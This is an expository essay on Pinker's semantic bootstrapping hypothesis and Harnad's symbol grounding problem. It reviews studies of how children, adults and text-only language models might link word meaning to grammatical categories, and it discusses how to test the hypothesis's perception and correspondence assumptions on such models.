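# Semantic bootstrapping as a test of whether language models get grounded meaning from text alone

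## What semantic bootstrapping assumes and what symbol grounding asks

Semantic bootstrapping is a hypothesis about how young children begin to learn the grammar of their first language. The psychologist Steven Pinker proposed it in 1982 and developed it in his 1984 book, *Language Learnability and Language Development*. On his account, children understand something of what people are talking about before they know any grammar, and they use that understanding to work out which words are nouns, which are verbs, and which phrase is the subject of a sentence.

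Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learn grammar from examples. A text-only model learns it from written words, without images, sound or action. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether words can mean anything to such a system. The dispute goes back to what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem in 1990. Pinker's hypothesis is useful because it rests on two fairly definite assumptions about how a learner gets from meaning to grammar, and researchers can ask whether either one holds for a text-only model.

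### The bootstrapping problem

A child learns a language from sounds and the situations in which people make them. The child ends up with a grammar whose rules concern nouns, verbs, subjects and objects, but none of these is labelled in speech. Nouns have no special tone of voice and no fixed place in the sentence across the world's languages. English speakers can identify a noun by checking whether it follows "the" or takes a plural "-s", but the check works only for someone who already knows how English uses them. As Pinker pointed out in his textbook chapter *Language Acquisition*, even a child born knowing that nouns exist would still have to find them in other people's speech. Researchers call this the bootstrapping problem.

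Pinker (1979), in *Formal models of language learning*, asked what language the single sentence "the dog barks" could have come from. It could be English, a language made up of every three-word string, a language made up of every sequence of article, noun and verb, or a language containing only that sentence. Hearing more sentences rules out some of these candidates, but infinitely many grammars remain compatible with any finite sample. So the learner needs something else, perhaps a built-in preference for some grammars over others or a second source of evidence.

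Around 1980 Michael Maratsos and Mary Anne Chalkley suggested that children track distributional information, meaning which words occur with which others and in what order, and group words with similar patterns into the same class. Pinker thought this was circular. A child can hear that a word came first in its sentence, but that reveals little about the word's category. The facts that do identify a category, such as a verb's agreement with its subject, are available only to a child who has already found the subject. He also thought there were far too many possible correlations to test, including ones a child would have no reason to check, such as whether sentences with "cat" in third place must end in a plural.

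These objections look weaker now than they did in the 1980s, because text-only models learn from distributional patterns and almost always write grammatical sentences. But the models are trained on far more words than any child hears, so their success doesn't settle how children learn grammar.

### From a scene to a rule

Pinker's solution was that the child starts from meaning. Suppose a child watches a dog run after a cat while a parent says "the dog chased the cat". The child already has some idea of what "dog", "cat" and "chase" refer to, from hearing them earlier in situations that made their meanings clear. Pinker's 1984 book lists some ways this might happen: the parent says the word on its own, stresses it, or uses it in a sentence where it is the only unfamiliar word. The child can tell from the scene that the dog and the cat are objects, that chasing is an action, and that the dog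 is doing the chasing.

Object, action and agent (the one who acts) are semantic categories, or kinds of meaning. Noun and verb are syntactic categories, or kinds of word that behave alike in the grammar, and functions such as subject can conveniently be grouped with them. The child now uses the semantic categories to infer the syntactic ones. Words for objects are nouns, so "dog" and "cat" are nouns. Words for actions are verbs, so "chased" is a verb. The agent is the subject and the thing affected by the action is the grammatical object, so "the dog" is the subject and "the cat" is the grammatical object. Linguists call this kind of regular match between a role in an event and a place in the sentence a linking rule.

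With those labels in place the sentence becomes evidence about English. The child can draw a tree of its structure and read rules off the tree:

- a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase;
- a noun phrase is a noun, with or without a determiner (a word such as "the") in front;
- a verb phrase is a verb followed by a noun phrase.

The child also learns dictionary entries, for example that "chase" is a verb whose subject is the chaser and whose object is the one chased. An Irish child watching the same chase would make the same inferences but learn a different word order, because Irish puts the verb before its subject. Once children know which words are verbs, they can learn inflection by checking whether "-ed" goes with events that are over, or whether "-s" goes with a singular subject. They don't need to check whether the ending depends on features like the dog's colour.

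So far every word has had a visible counterpart. Pinker then considers "The situation justifies drastic measures." Nobody can point at a situation as one points at a dog, and a child cannot watch justifying. But "situation" comes after "the" and before the verb phrase, where the child has learned to expect a noun, so it must be a noun. "Justifies" appears where verbs go and has a verb's ending. The same reasoning covers "John received a package", in which John is the subject although he does nothing in particular. A child who has used agents to learn where subjects go, and remembers that position, can place John in the sentence, whereas the rule "agent words come before action words" would not help.

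Learners therefore use meaning to get started and later rely mostly on distributional information. In his 1982 paper, Pinker described the semantic clues as flags that could become dormant once they were no longer needed. In the doctoral thesis *Identifying Verbs Early in Language Learning*, McPherson (1995) objected that Pinker never explained how or why learners stop using these clues.

Others had proposed parts of the idea before Pinker. Kenneth Wexler and Peter Culicover, in a 1980 book, proposed that children learn the meanings of many words from the situations in which they hear them. Jane Grimshaw proposed in 1981 that the learner assigns each word a default category according to what it names, noun for an object and verb for an action, unless there is evidence to the contrary. John Macnamara suggested in 1982 that children begin with classes such as "words for kinds of objects", which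 become grammatical classes when the child drops the semantic description and keeps the grouping. Pinker agreed with Grimshaw, and not Macnamara, that the child has noun and verb as formal categories from the start and needs meaning only to find out which words belong in them.

### The two assumptions

The perception assumption is that the learner can work out what words and simple sentences mean from the situation before knowing the grammar. The correspondence assumption is that semantic and syntactic categories correlate, and that the learner expects them to.

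In the semantic bootstrapping hypothesis, "semantic" refers narrowly to concepts such as object, action and agent, which children have before language and apply to what they see. The child need not understand sentences as an adult does, by combining word meanings according to grammatical rules, since the child is still learning those rules. In Pinker's account, the child does represent what a whole utterance is about, but works this out from the scene and a few known words, without using the utterance's grammar.

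The perceived meaning can also be incomplete. Snedeker (2000) noted in *Cross-Situational Observation and the Semantic Bootstrapping Hypothesis* that a child needs only the aspects of a word's meaning that matter for its syntax. A child who takes "chase" to mean "run" still has an action word and will still classify it as a verb. But in Snedeker's description of the hypothesis, the learner must first build a large and varied vocabulary by observation, then use the correspondences to assign categories. If observation yields nouns but hardly any verbs, as her experiments with adults suggested, the learner has very few verbs to categorize in the second step.

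Another difficulty with the perception assumption is that Pinker did not define "agent" or "physical object", as he said in a note to the 1984 book. That would be harmless for many scientific terms, but this explanation depends on the child having the concept of an agent, and it is hard to check whether a learner has a concept that the theory does not define. Anyone who applies the hypothesis to a language model has the same problem, and has to decide what counts as an agent before looking for that concept inside the model.

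The correspondence assumption is weaker than it may sound, because it runs mainly in one direction. In basic sentences, nouns name physical objects, but many nouns name something else, such as warmth or a day. In terms of probabilities,

P(noun | the word names a physical object) ≈ 1,

while P(the word names a physical object | noun) is a good deal lower. Likewise an agent, where the verb has one, is the subject of a basic sentence in language after language, though plenty of subjects are not agents. The restriction to basic sentences matters. In "the cat was chased by the dog" the agent comes last, and a child who applied the linking rule to that sentence would conclude that English subjects follow their verbs. The hypothesis needs early speech to children to be fairly free of such sentences, or else needs children to discount them.

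Linking rules also depend on fine details of meaning. English speakers pour water into a glass but fill a glass with water, so the direct object is the water in one case and the glass in the other, even though both verbs can describe the same event. Pinker and his colleagues explained the difference by saying that the object names whatever the verb specifies as changing. "Pour" specifies how the water moves, and "fill" specifies what state the glass ends up in. *Syntactic vs. Semantic Bootstrapping* (1999), a set of university course notes, summarises this work, including their admission that a parent's verb will not always match the child's view of the event. So a child may perceive the event correctly and still pick the wrong participant as the one affected.

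McPherson raised a deeper objection, that the correspondences between meaning and grammar look arbitrary. If a verb is defined only by its grammatical behaviour, the theory doesn't explain why action words turn out to be verbs rather than prepositions. Pinker answered, in effect, that human languages are like this and that children come equipped to expect it. That may satisfy someone interested only in children, but the objection matters more for a machine, which has no such inborn expectation and would have to learn it from its data, if it learns it at all.

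### The opposite direction

The psychologist Lila Gleitman doubted that children could learn many verbs by watching. She and Barbara Landau proposed that the inference often goes the other way, from grammar to meaning, with children using the sentence structures around a verb to work out what it means. Gleitman (1990), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings*, called this syntactic bootstrapping. "Put" appears with three noun phrases, as in "John put the ball on the table", and putting involves someone who puts, a thing, and a place. "See" can take a whole clause, as in "let's see if there's cheese in the refrigerator", because one can see that something is the case. Nobody says "let's put if there's cheese". A child who notices which verbs turn up in which structures has a clue to their meaning, even for verbs like "think" that describe nothing visible.

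Gleitman described her proposal as the reverse of semantic bootstrapping, but she expected children to use both. Pinker also thought the two were compatible, because he took semantic bootstrapping to be about how children learn syntax and Gleitman's hypothesis to be about how they learn verb meanings. In *How could a child use verb syntax to learn verb semantics* (1994), he accepted that a verb's sentence structure might help a child work out which perspective on an event the verb takes, as with "chase" and "flee". But he found no evidence that observation is in principle unable to supply the verb's content.

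The distinction matters for a text-only model because syntactic bootstrapping starts from sentence structure, which text has plenty of, while semantic bootstrapping starts from a perceived scene.

### Learning from text alone

A text-only model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out random. Training consists of showing it a passage of text and having it assign a probability to each possible next word (strictly, to the next token, which may be only part of a word). The training program then measures how badly it did. For a passage of n words the usual measure, or loss, is

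L = −(1/n) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. If the model has read "the dog chased the" and gives "cat" a probability of 0.1, that word adds about 2.3 to the sum (using natural logarithms); at 0.5 it would add about 0.7. The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of words. Some models fill in hidden words in the middle of a sentence instead, but the principle is the same. At no point does anyone tell the model that "dog" is a noun, and at no point does it meet a dog. Whatever it ends up with, grammatical or otherwise, it has because that helped to predict words.

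### Harnad's dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how the symbols in a system could mean something to the system itself, not just to the people who interpret them. A calculator's "7", for example, means seven to the person reading the display, not to the calculator. To explain what was missing, he imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up a character leads the learner only to other characters, which must be looked up in turn.

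A person who already speaks another language might eventually make sense of the dictionary, much as codebreakers do with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and on experience of the world. Harnad thought the real problem was learning Chinese from the dictionary as a first language, with neither to draw on. He proposed connecting a basic set of symbols to the ability to recognise, through the senses, the things they name. Other symbols could then get their meaning from combinations of these, so someone who can recognise horses and stripes can understand "zebra" from a description.

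Harnad had in mind the symbolic programs of his day, which applied explicit rules to symbols based on their shape. Language models work differently, and later writers disagree about how far his argument applies to them. But their training text is like the dictionary in the way that matters to him, because it relates words to other words.

Pinker and Harnad asked different questions, but both worried about a circle of terms defined only by one another, and both used perception to break it. Pinker wanted to know how a child gets to grammar, and he assumed that the child already has concepts and can see what words refer to. In Harnad's terms, the child's first words are grounded before bootstrapping begins. A text-only model starts without that grounding. If it learns grammar without perceived meaning, then at least one learner does not need the route Pinker proposed, but it remains open whether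 anything in the model plays the role that perceived meaning plays for the child.

Researchers have run parts of such a test, but apparently nobody has yet run all of it on a text-only model. The test depends on two questions. The first is whether each assumption can be checked in a model that perceives no situations and starts with no expectations about how meaning and grammar correspond. The second is whether failing on one assumption would be evidence that the model's words are ungrounded, or only that it learns grammar differently from children.

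## Choosing a stand-in for perceived meaning

The perception assumption is about what reaches the learner. In Pinker's account the child's input comes in pairs. If s is a sentence and m the meaning that the child infers for it, the child receives

(s₁, m₁), (s₂, m₂), (s₃, m₃), …

A text-only model receives the sentences s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and its training loss doesn't include the perceived meaning m. The model therefore doesn't meet the perception assumption, whatever it learns.

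Measuring the finished model cannot show that it meets the perception assumption, which concerns a learner who gets agents from the situation. If a researcher found a pattern of activity inside the model that reliably marks the agent of a sentence, the model would still have extracted that pattern from words. The assumption also says that meaning comes before grammar. A researcher could check the order by saving copies of the model during training and seeing whether agents become detectable before subjects do. Even if they did, the agents would still have come from text.

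A situation described in text can't replace a perceived one for a learner who doesn't yet know the grammar, because the description is itself made of sentences. Before the sentence "the dog chased the cat", a story may have described a garden, a dog, and a cat on a wall. The learner can't use that description to get started on the grammar, whereas a child can see the garden without knowing any grammar.

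Anyone who wants to apply Pinker's hypothesis to a text-only model therefore has to decide what, if anything, will stand in for perceived meaning. There are four options:

- accept that the model perceives nothing and see what it learns anyway;
- ask whether text carries the same information indirectly;
- add a meaning signal, such as a logical formula or an image, to the training text;
- compare the model with people who have less access than usual to the situations around them.

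How good a stand-in needs to be depends on how much meaning children can actually perceive.

### How much children can perceive

Pinker conceded that pairing every sentence with its meaning is an idealization. Children miss words, and at first they can't take in a sentence's whole meaning from its context. He thought the idealization reasonable because children have a current picture of the objects and events around them, some sense of what other people intend, and the meanings of familiar words. He also cited a 1977 finding by the psychologist Dan Slobin that people can usually work out what a parent was saying from the words in a transcript, even without their order. Unlike a child at the start, those people presumably already know what the words mean.

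Gleitman was more doubtful, because parents don't narrate events as they happen. A mother who comes home and opens the door asks about the child's day and doesn't mention the door. "Eat your peas!" is worse, since a parent says it when the child is not eating the peas. Gleitman cited a study by Beckwith, Tinker and Bloom of about 8,000 utterances containing verbs, all addressed to children between 13 and 23 months old. In some 3,000 of them, the things the nouns referred to were absent. Thirty of the 80 sentences with "open" and 55 of the 566 with "put" were not about the here and now. These counts show how often what was said matched the scene. Gleitman expected a much worse match when starting from events and looking for the words, because people open doors all day without saying "open".

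Her hardest cases were pairs of verbs that describe a single event. Whenever hounds chase a fox, the fox is fleeing from them. A child who hears a new verb while watching can't tell from the scene whether it means "chase" or "flee", and watching more chases won't help. The same is true of "buy" and "sell", and of "give" and "receive". Each verb expresses a perspective on the event, and that perspective isn't visible in the scene.

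Pinker replied that some situations distinguish the verbs. A person can flee a city without the city chasing them, and "I bought a Coke from the machine" sounds more natural than "the machine sold me a Coke". Gleitman granted that such situations exist, but she thought them too rare to matter, because a child who tolerates all the mismatches around "open" won't give up a guess about "flee" after one odd use. The problem extends to grammar. If the child takes the hounds to be the agent, "the fox fled the hounds" misleads them about English word order as much as a passive sentence would.

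In *Human Simulations of Vocabulary Learning*, Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues (1998) tried to measure how much a situation reveals about a word's meaning. They filmed four mothers at home, each playing for about an hour with a child aged 18 to 24 months, and picked the 24 nouns and 24 verbs that the mothers used most. They then showed 84 undergraduates clips with the sound off, using a beep to mark the moment the mother said the mystery word. A clip usually began about 30 seconds before the word and ended ten seconds after it. Students heard six beeps for each word, so they could compare several uses before making a final guess. Each student tried eight nouns and eight verbs.

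In their final guesses, the students identified 45% of the nouns and 15% of the verbs. At least one student got each noun right, but nobody identified "know", "like", "love", "say", "think", "have", "make" or "pop". For 18 of the 24 verbs, the most popular final answer was wrong. As they watched more clips, the students increasingly chose "look", which fits almost anything a mother does with a toddler. When other students rated how easily each word called up a mental image, nearly all the nouns scored higher than nearly all the verbs, so the students may have identified more nouns because the nouns were easier to picture.

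Gillette and colleagues warned against reading the percentages as rates of learning in real life, because a child may hear a word hundreds of times and sees more of the room than a camera does. They put more weight on the gap between nouns and verbs, though the gap was negligible on one of their three word lists.

The experiment's scoring was stricter than semantic bootstrapping requires. Students had to give the exact word, though a student who wrote "throw" when the mother had said "push" had still written an action word. But the experimenters also told the students in advance whether each word was a noun or a verb, which semantic bootstrapping is supposed to let the child discover.

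Medina, Snedeker and colleagues (2011), in *How words can and cannot be learned by observation*, withheld that hint. They also used scenes from a wider range of daily life, such as baths and meals, and shuffled the clips so that viewers couldn't compare one use of a word with the next. Viewers correctly guessed 17% of the nouns and 6% of the verbs, according to Gleitman and Trueswell (2018), in *Easy Words*. At least half the viewers guessed the right word for only 7% of the 288 clips, none of which involved a verb. For 90% of the clips, fewer than a third of the viewers guessed correctly.

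All these viewers were adults guessing words they already knew. *Seeking Meaning*, a 2025 study of verb learning that uses the same method, acknowledges the criticism that this task is very different from learning a first language, and likens it to learning a second one. That weakens any direct comparison with children. However, the adults had all the concepts they needed, so immature minds can't explain their failures. When Medina and colleagues gave a shorter version to twelve children aged three to five, the children scored 53% on the informative clips and 22% on the uninformative ones, so the clips that helped adults helped them too. A toddler does have the advantage over all these viewers of knowing its own mother and toys.

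### What each option can test

If we accept that the model perceives nothing, we can still ask whether a learner can find the grammatical categories without any scenes. A success would show that perceived meaning isn't necessary for that task, at least with as much text as the model had, though children might still use it. Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2026) make the same kind of argument about inborn preferences in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings Revisited*. If a learner without strong inborn preferences acquires some feature of language, then such preferences aren't necessary to explain how people acquire it.

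Text might instead carry the same information indirectly. The best human evidence on this comes from an experiment that Snedeker and Gleitman, in *Why It Is Hard to Label Our Concepts*, ran with the 24 verbs most common in the same recordings. They divided 84 students into seven groups, of which three received a single kind of clue:

- One group watched the muted videos and identified 18% of the verbs.
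- Another saw only the nouns and pronouns from each sentence, so that "Did you play with the elephant?" became "elephant, you". This group got 17%.
- A third group saw the sentence with nonsense in place of its main words, as in "Did er PILK with the ramermok?", and got 38%.

The other groups received combinations of these clues, and the students who received all three identified nearly 80%. *Hard Words* (Gleitman, Cassidy and colleagues, 2005) reports that participants never guessed "know" from the scenes but almost always got it from the sentence frames, while the reverse was true for "go". For a verb like "know", a transcript contains more of the relevant information than the scene does.

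But the frames can't take the place of perception at the start of learning. Someone who can use "Did er PILK with the ramermok?" as a clue already knows a good deal of English grammar, so this is syntactic bootstrapping, not semantic. The noun lists are more promising because using them takes no grammar, and they helped with verbs about as much as the videos did. Even so, the students understood the nouns and were finding labels for concepts they already had. They were like Harnad's learner who tackles the Chinese dictionary already knowing another language, which the text-only model doesn't. So this option can test whether the information is in the text and whether a learner can extract it, but it can't show that a learner who starts with no concepts would end up with the same thing as a child who perceives the scene.

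Only a meaning signal can stand in for m, and a model that receives one is no longer text-only. The test compares two copies of a model, one trained with the signal and one without it, and the result depends heavily on what the signal contains. A logical formula that labels the agent of every sentence gives the model a category that Pinker assumed the child already had, and does so far more reliably than real life would. With an image, the model has to find the agent itself. The experiments with muted videos suggest that a realistic signal would often be missing, would usually be ambiguous, and would be clearer for objects than for actions. If a model learned grammar faster from a perfect signal, that would show that meaning can help, but not that the meaning available to a child would be enough.

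### People with less to perceive

People with limited perception seem a natural comparison for a text-only model, and researchers have studied two relevant groups. In 1973 the psycholinguist Susan Ervin-Tripp reported on hearing children of deaf parents who heard English only on radio and television. According to Pinker, they did not learn any speech from the broadcasts. He suggested that a child who doesn't know the language can hardly work out what the people in a programme are talking about, whereas a live speaker tends to talk about things at hand and responds to the child.

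Text-only models learn grammar, so children's failure to learn from radio doesn't carry over to them, even though listening to the radio is about as close as a child comes to their position. One likely reason is that a model works through its text systematically and adjusts itself after every prediction error, while a child can stop listening. Television is harder to reconcile with the perception assumption, because it supplied pictures along with the speech and still wasn't enough. Seeing a scene may help a child only when a person is there to connect the words to it. If so, a model trained on captioned images would also lack something that children have.

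Blind children, by contrast, learn language with few problems. Gleitman and Barbara Landau studied how they learn the meanings of words for seeing. When an experimenter told one blind child to touch a table but not look at it, she tapped it. When told she could look at it, she explored all its surfaces with her hands. When asked to "look up", a blind three-year-old kept her head still and searched the space above her, while sighted children of the same age turned their faces upwards even when blindfolded.

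Landau and Gleitman expected a simple explanation, that the mother said "look" and "see" when something was within the child's reach and the child concluded that the words meant exploring by hand. They checked this against 1,640 of the mother's utterances. An object was within reach for 72% of the uses of "look" and only 39% of the uses of "see", compared with over 95% for "put", "give" and "hold". On that evidence, "hold" should have been the word for exploring things by hand. The figures rose once they separated the sentences by structure and set aside ones like "You look like a kangaroo in those overalls". For the basic patterns, such as "look at" followed by a noun phrase, an object was within reach every time with "look" and 72% of the time with "see". Whether an object was within reach was therefore a reliable clue to meaning only in combination with sentence structure.

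Colour words are closer to a text-only model's situation, because a blind child can't learn them by touch. The children knew that a cow might be green and an idea could not, but they didn't know which property of a cow the word described. When asked why the flowers in the woods were pink, one child answered "Because we name them pink!" The children had learned what kind of thing a colour word applies to without being able to pick out the colour, and a text-only model might learn a similar amount about every word. But a blind child has handled objects, perhaps including cows or flowers, and has a mother who talks about whatever the child is holding. Studying people who lack a sense can show which parts of a word's meaning depend on that sense. No group of people lacks every sense, so none can be matched with the model.

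### Small models and large ones

The remaining choice is whether to train a small model from scratch on a known corpus or use a large one that somebody else has trained. Zhu and colleagues trained two kinds of model from scratch, with 14 million and 117 million parameters, on about 10 million tokens of child-directed speech from CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with children. They wanted to remove particular cues from the text and see what the models then failed to learn. The models had words without scenes, almost the reverse of what the undergraduates got from the muted videos. The models are strictly text-only, and anyone can check what they were trained on. They do get some help that a child doesn't, because a transcriber has already separated the speech into words.

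Corpus size also affects whether a model has to generalize. Pinker once estimated that a child would have to hear about 140 million sentences to learn every combination of noun, phrase and sentence position separately for 20,000 nouns, without a general category of noun. That would take more than a century of listening to one sentence every ten seconds for ten hours a day. The corpus that Zhu and colleagues used has about three million sentences. A model that handles nouns properly after being trained on only those must be generalizing from some nouns to others, which is at least part of having the category. Zhu and colleagues put the training text of the largest current models at up to tens of trillions of words. A model trained on that much text could, in principle, have encountered a great many of the combinations individually.

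A small model may fail because it is too small or was trained on too little text, so we learn little about text in general from its failure. A large model's failure is more informative, since a shortage of text can't explain it. Its successes are harder to interpret because web text contains material that bears directly on the test.

Captions are one possible stand-in, because the person who wrote "a dog chasing a cat" under a photograph had seen the photograph. A model that reads the caption sees nothing, so it still fails the perception assumption. Captions also describe visible events plainly and usually name the agent first, which parents seldom do when talking to children. Results from a model trained on captions would therefore exaggerate how much information about scenes ordinary conversation carries.

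Grammar books create a different problem because they state the correspondence assumption outright. A model that has read that a noun is the name of a person, place or thing could connect objects with nouns on that basis alone. The connection would then not show whether a learner can discover the match from the way people use words.

The test sentences may also be in the training text. Pinker's chapter is on a public web page, including his cat and rat example and the grammar rules a child could infer from such a sentence, and the report by Gillette and colleagues is in an open repository. If a model was trained on these texts, it could answer correctly from recall. New sentences and invented words avoid this problem, but not the problems raised by captions and grammar books.

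A large model must also have been trained only on text. A model that learned from pictures as well doesn't become text-only because a researcher types the questions. A product's name is a poor guide, since a developer can add images to the training data between versions. Researchers need the developer's account of the training data for the exact version they use, and without one they can't claim to have tested the hypothesis on text alone. A small model with a known corpus avoids all of these problems, so it is the better choice for the main test. A large model is most useful afterwards, for checking whether something a small model failed to learn was missing from the text or could be learned from more text.

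## Measuring whether meaning and grammar line up in the text itself

The correspondence assumption is that the learner expects meaning and grammar to match, and that the two do match in the language. The second part is easier to check. A researcher can take a sample of the speech or writing that the learner receives and count how often words for things are nouns, words for actions are verbs, and agents are subjects.

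Researchers should measure the correlation between meaning and grammar in a corpus before they study a model trained on it. If the correlation were missing, the model couldn't have learned it from that corpus, and there would be no need to look for it inside the model. Even if the correlation is present, the model may not learn it, because the training text lacks the semantic labels that researchers use to find it.

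### Making the count

The researcher gives each noun and verb in the sample two labels. The semantic label records whether the word names a thing, an action or something else. The syntactic label records whether it is a noun or a verb, judged only by its grammatical behaviour, such as whether it follows "the" or takes "-ed". The two judgements must be independent. If a coder decides that "kiss" in "give me a kiss" isn't an action because it is a noun, the coder builds a correlation between meaning and grammar into the data. It helps to have different people assign the two kinds of label, and to have two people assign the semantic labels separately to check how often they agree.

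Suppose that a sample of 500 nouns and 500 verbs gave these counts (the numbers are invented):

| The word names | Nouns | Verbs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a thing | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| an action | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| something else | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Reading along the rows gives the probability of a grammatical category given a meaning:

P(noun | thing) = 400/400 = 100%

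P(verb | action) = 350/400 = 87.5%

Reading down the verb column gives the probability of a meaning given a grammatical category:

P(action | verb) = 350/500 = 70%

Bootstrapping depends on the rows, because the child starts with a word's meaning and has to infer its category. The 150 verbs that don't name actions, such as "know" and "have", do little harm, because the child can classify them later from their grammar. The 50 action nouns can do more harm. A child who hears "time for a bath", thinks of bathing and takes "bath" for a verb may also conclude that English verbs can follow "a", and so misread other sentences.

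Formal prose might look quite different, because its writers like to turn actions into nouns, as in "the destruction of the bridge delayed the evacuation". Suppose that the 500 nouns now include 200 things, 150 actions and 150 other words, and that only 200 of the 500 verbs name actions. Then

P(verb | action) = 200/350 ≈ 57%,

which is little better than tossing a coin when half the words are verbs. Every word for a thing is still a noun. A learner of this text could use meaning to find nouns but would need some other way to find verbs.

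One summary of the whole table is the share of words that someone would classify correctly by always guessing the most common category for each meaning. In the first sample, they would guess noun for words that name things and verb for all others, and would be right 90% of the time. In the formal prose, the same strategy is right 70% of the time. Someone who ignored meaning would be right 50% of the time in both. This figure is useful for comparing corpora, but it doesn't show that the entire drop from 90% to 70% comes from words that don't name things.

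The method also works for phrases. The researcher labels each noun phrase as the agent, the thing affected, or something else, and separately as subject, object, or neither. The researcher then calculates how often an agent is a subject.

### Counts of speech to children

Rondal and Cession (1990), in *Input evidence regarding the semantic bootstrapping hypothesis*, did such a count on the speech of 18 mothers to their children, recorded in two half-hour sessions each. The children's own utterances averaged between one and three units long. Pinker and Hochberg had written an unpublished paper on the subject in 1985.

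Rondal and Cession found a nearly perfect match between meaning and grammar. The mothers used nouns for all persons and things and verbs for all actions. Every agent of an action and every cause of an event was the subject of its sentence. Everything affected by an action was an object, as were all goals, locations and instruments, although Rondal and Cession included "oblique" objects, such as "the table" in "put it on the table". Most descriptions of attributes used adjectives. The results hardly differed between the children who spoke least and those who spoke most.

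These are the probabilities that bootstrapping needs. They also suggest that the mothers used few or no passives, since a passive makes the thing affected the subject. But 100% is surprising for natural conversation, because mothers say things like "give me a kiss", and a coder has to decide whether that kiss is an action.

A larger study did count such cases. Feijoo, Muñoz and colleagues (2017), in *When Meaning Is Not Enough*, took speech to four English-learning children of about two from the CHILDES transcripts, some 364,000 words in all. They set aside grammatical words like "the" and sorted the remaining 139,624 occurrences into nouns and non-nouns, the non-nouns being verbs, adjectives and adverbs. For words like "kiss" and "brush" they searched the transcripts to find out how often each was a noun and how often a verb. Two raters assigned the semantic categories and agreed closely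 (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their counts come to this:

| What the word names | Occurrences as a noun | Occurrences as a non-noun |
|---|---|---|
| an individual (proper names) | 9,516 | 0 |
| an ordinary object, such as a dog or a chair | 25,369 | 0 |
| a substance, such as milk | 2,655 | 0 |
| an action | 1,419 | 46,530 |
| a place, event, role, time, quantity or broad class | 12,618 | 1,318 |
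| none of these | 0 | 40,199 |

Of the 47,949 occurrences of action words, 97% were not nouns. The share falls to 92% if each distinct word is counted once per child, because parents repeat their most common action verbs far more than their action nouns. The share that were verbs must be slightly lower, since the non-nouns include adjectives such as "noisy", which Feijoo and colleagues counted as an action word. By either count, the share is closer to that in the first invented table than to that in the formal prose.

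The zeros in the last column are less informative than they look, because Feijoo and colleagues defined their object category as common count nouns for everyday things, which excluded verbs. The object labels therefore depended on grammar, and the perfect score for object words follows from the definition. The action category is the better test because it was open to both nouns and verbs.

The match was much looser in the other direction, with only about half the nouns naming ordinary objects, whether counted as distinct words or as occurrences. Feijoo and colleagues ran a discriminant analysis, a statistical method that looks for the combination of cues that best separates two groups. Using meaning alone, it classified 98.7% of the distinct non-nouns correctly but only 67.9% of the distinct nouns. They also report 39.9% for noun occurrences, which is hard to reconcile with their table, where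 names, objects and substances account for 73% of those occurrences. They concluded that meaning is not enough for a child to classify words.

Pinker would probably agree, since in his account children recognize words like "lunch" and "morning" as nouns by their position. Feijoo and colleagues' other analysis fits that account fairly well. When they added six cues about the preceding word, such as whether it was "the", "a" or "my", the share of distinct nouns classified correctly rose from 67.9% to 90.1%. But a child has to discover that "the" is a clue to nouns, whereas the analysis was given the list of useful words in advance.

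### Counts of written text

Speech to toddlers is a poor guide to the text that most language models learn from, and apparently nobody has published the same table for web text. *Comprehensive Supersense Disambiguation of English Prepositions and Possessives* (2018) describes a corpus that could be used to make one, STREUSLE, which contains online customer reviews annotated with kinds of meaning and a grammatical analysis of every sentence. But the annotation scheme, described in *Lexical Semantic Recognition* (2020), has separate meaning labels for nouns and verbs, so cross-tabulating the labels with parts of speech would give a perfect correlation in any text. A researcher would first have to group the noun labels for acts and events with the verb labels for actions.

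Datasets for event detection, in which annotators mark the words that report an event, come close to providing the missing count. In *GLEN* (2023), a dataset covering thousands of kinds of event, over 96% of the marked words are verbs or nouns. The invented formal prose shows why this combined figure isn't enough. Action would be an excellent clue to grammatical category if nearly all of these words were verbs, and almost useless if half were nouns, but the published total would be the same either way.

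There is better evidence about grammatical subjects. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, tested how often people need word order to work out who did what to whom. They reduced English sentences from existing collections to a verb, subject and object, without endings or informative word order, as in "chewed, bone, dog". Participants picked the noun that was doing the action. Across four versions of the experiment, with 329 participants after exclusions, they chose the grammatical subject about 89% of the time. In a Russian version, 79 speakers did so 87% of the time.

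The experiment counted the subject as the right answer even when nothing in the sentence acts, as in "alternatives do not have requirements", so it measures how well word meanings predict the subject, which is slightly different from how often agents are subjects. The design also excluded passives, the main case where an English agent isn't the subject, because each sentence had to have both a subject and a direct object. Mahowald and colleagues also left out sentences with pronouns, about 85% of the original sample, because forms like "he" and "him" reveal the grammatical role.

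One of their side analyses gives a more independent count because it relies on whether each noun named something animate, which a coder can usually judge without knowing the noun's place in the sentence. In 484 of the English examples, one noun was animate and the other was not, and the animate noun was the subject in 436 of them, or 90%. Being animate isn't the same as being an agent, but it is one of the best clues that a participant is acting. In more than half of the English examples, both nouns were animate or neither was.

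### Labels from a text-trained tool

To avoid the slow work of labelling thousands of words by hand, Mahowald and colleagues used a computer to extend their test to 30 languages. They represented each word by a vector, a list of 300 numbers computed from the words that occur near it in Wikipedia. They then trained a small neural network to pick which of two nouns was the subject, given the vectors for both nouns and the verb. Its median accuracy was 87%. It scored 90% on a collection of English web text, which is the closest thing to a measurement of the link between word meaning and subjects in web text.

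But these vectors came from text, so using them to measure meaning makes the argument circular. The vector for "hammer" reflects the words that appear around it, including grammatical cues such as "the" before it and verbs after it. If a text-trained tool labels "hammer" a thing partly because it appears where nouns appear, then the finding that things are nouns is partly built into the labels. A language model asked to sort words into things and actions has the same weakness. In languages with case endings, the classifier could also use the endings to identify a word's grammatical role, because Mahowald and colleagues kept the words in their original forms.

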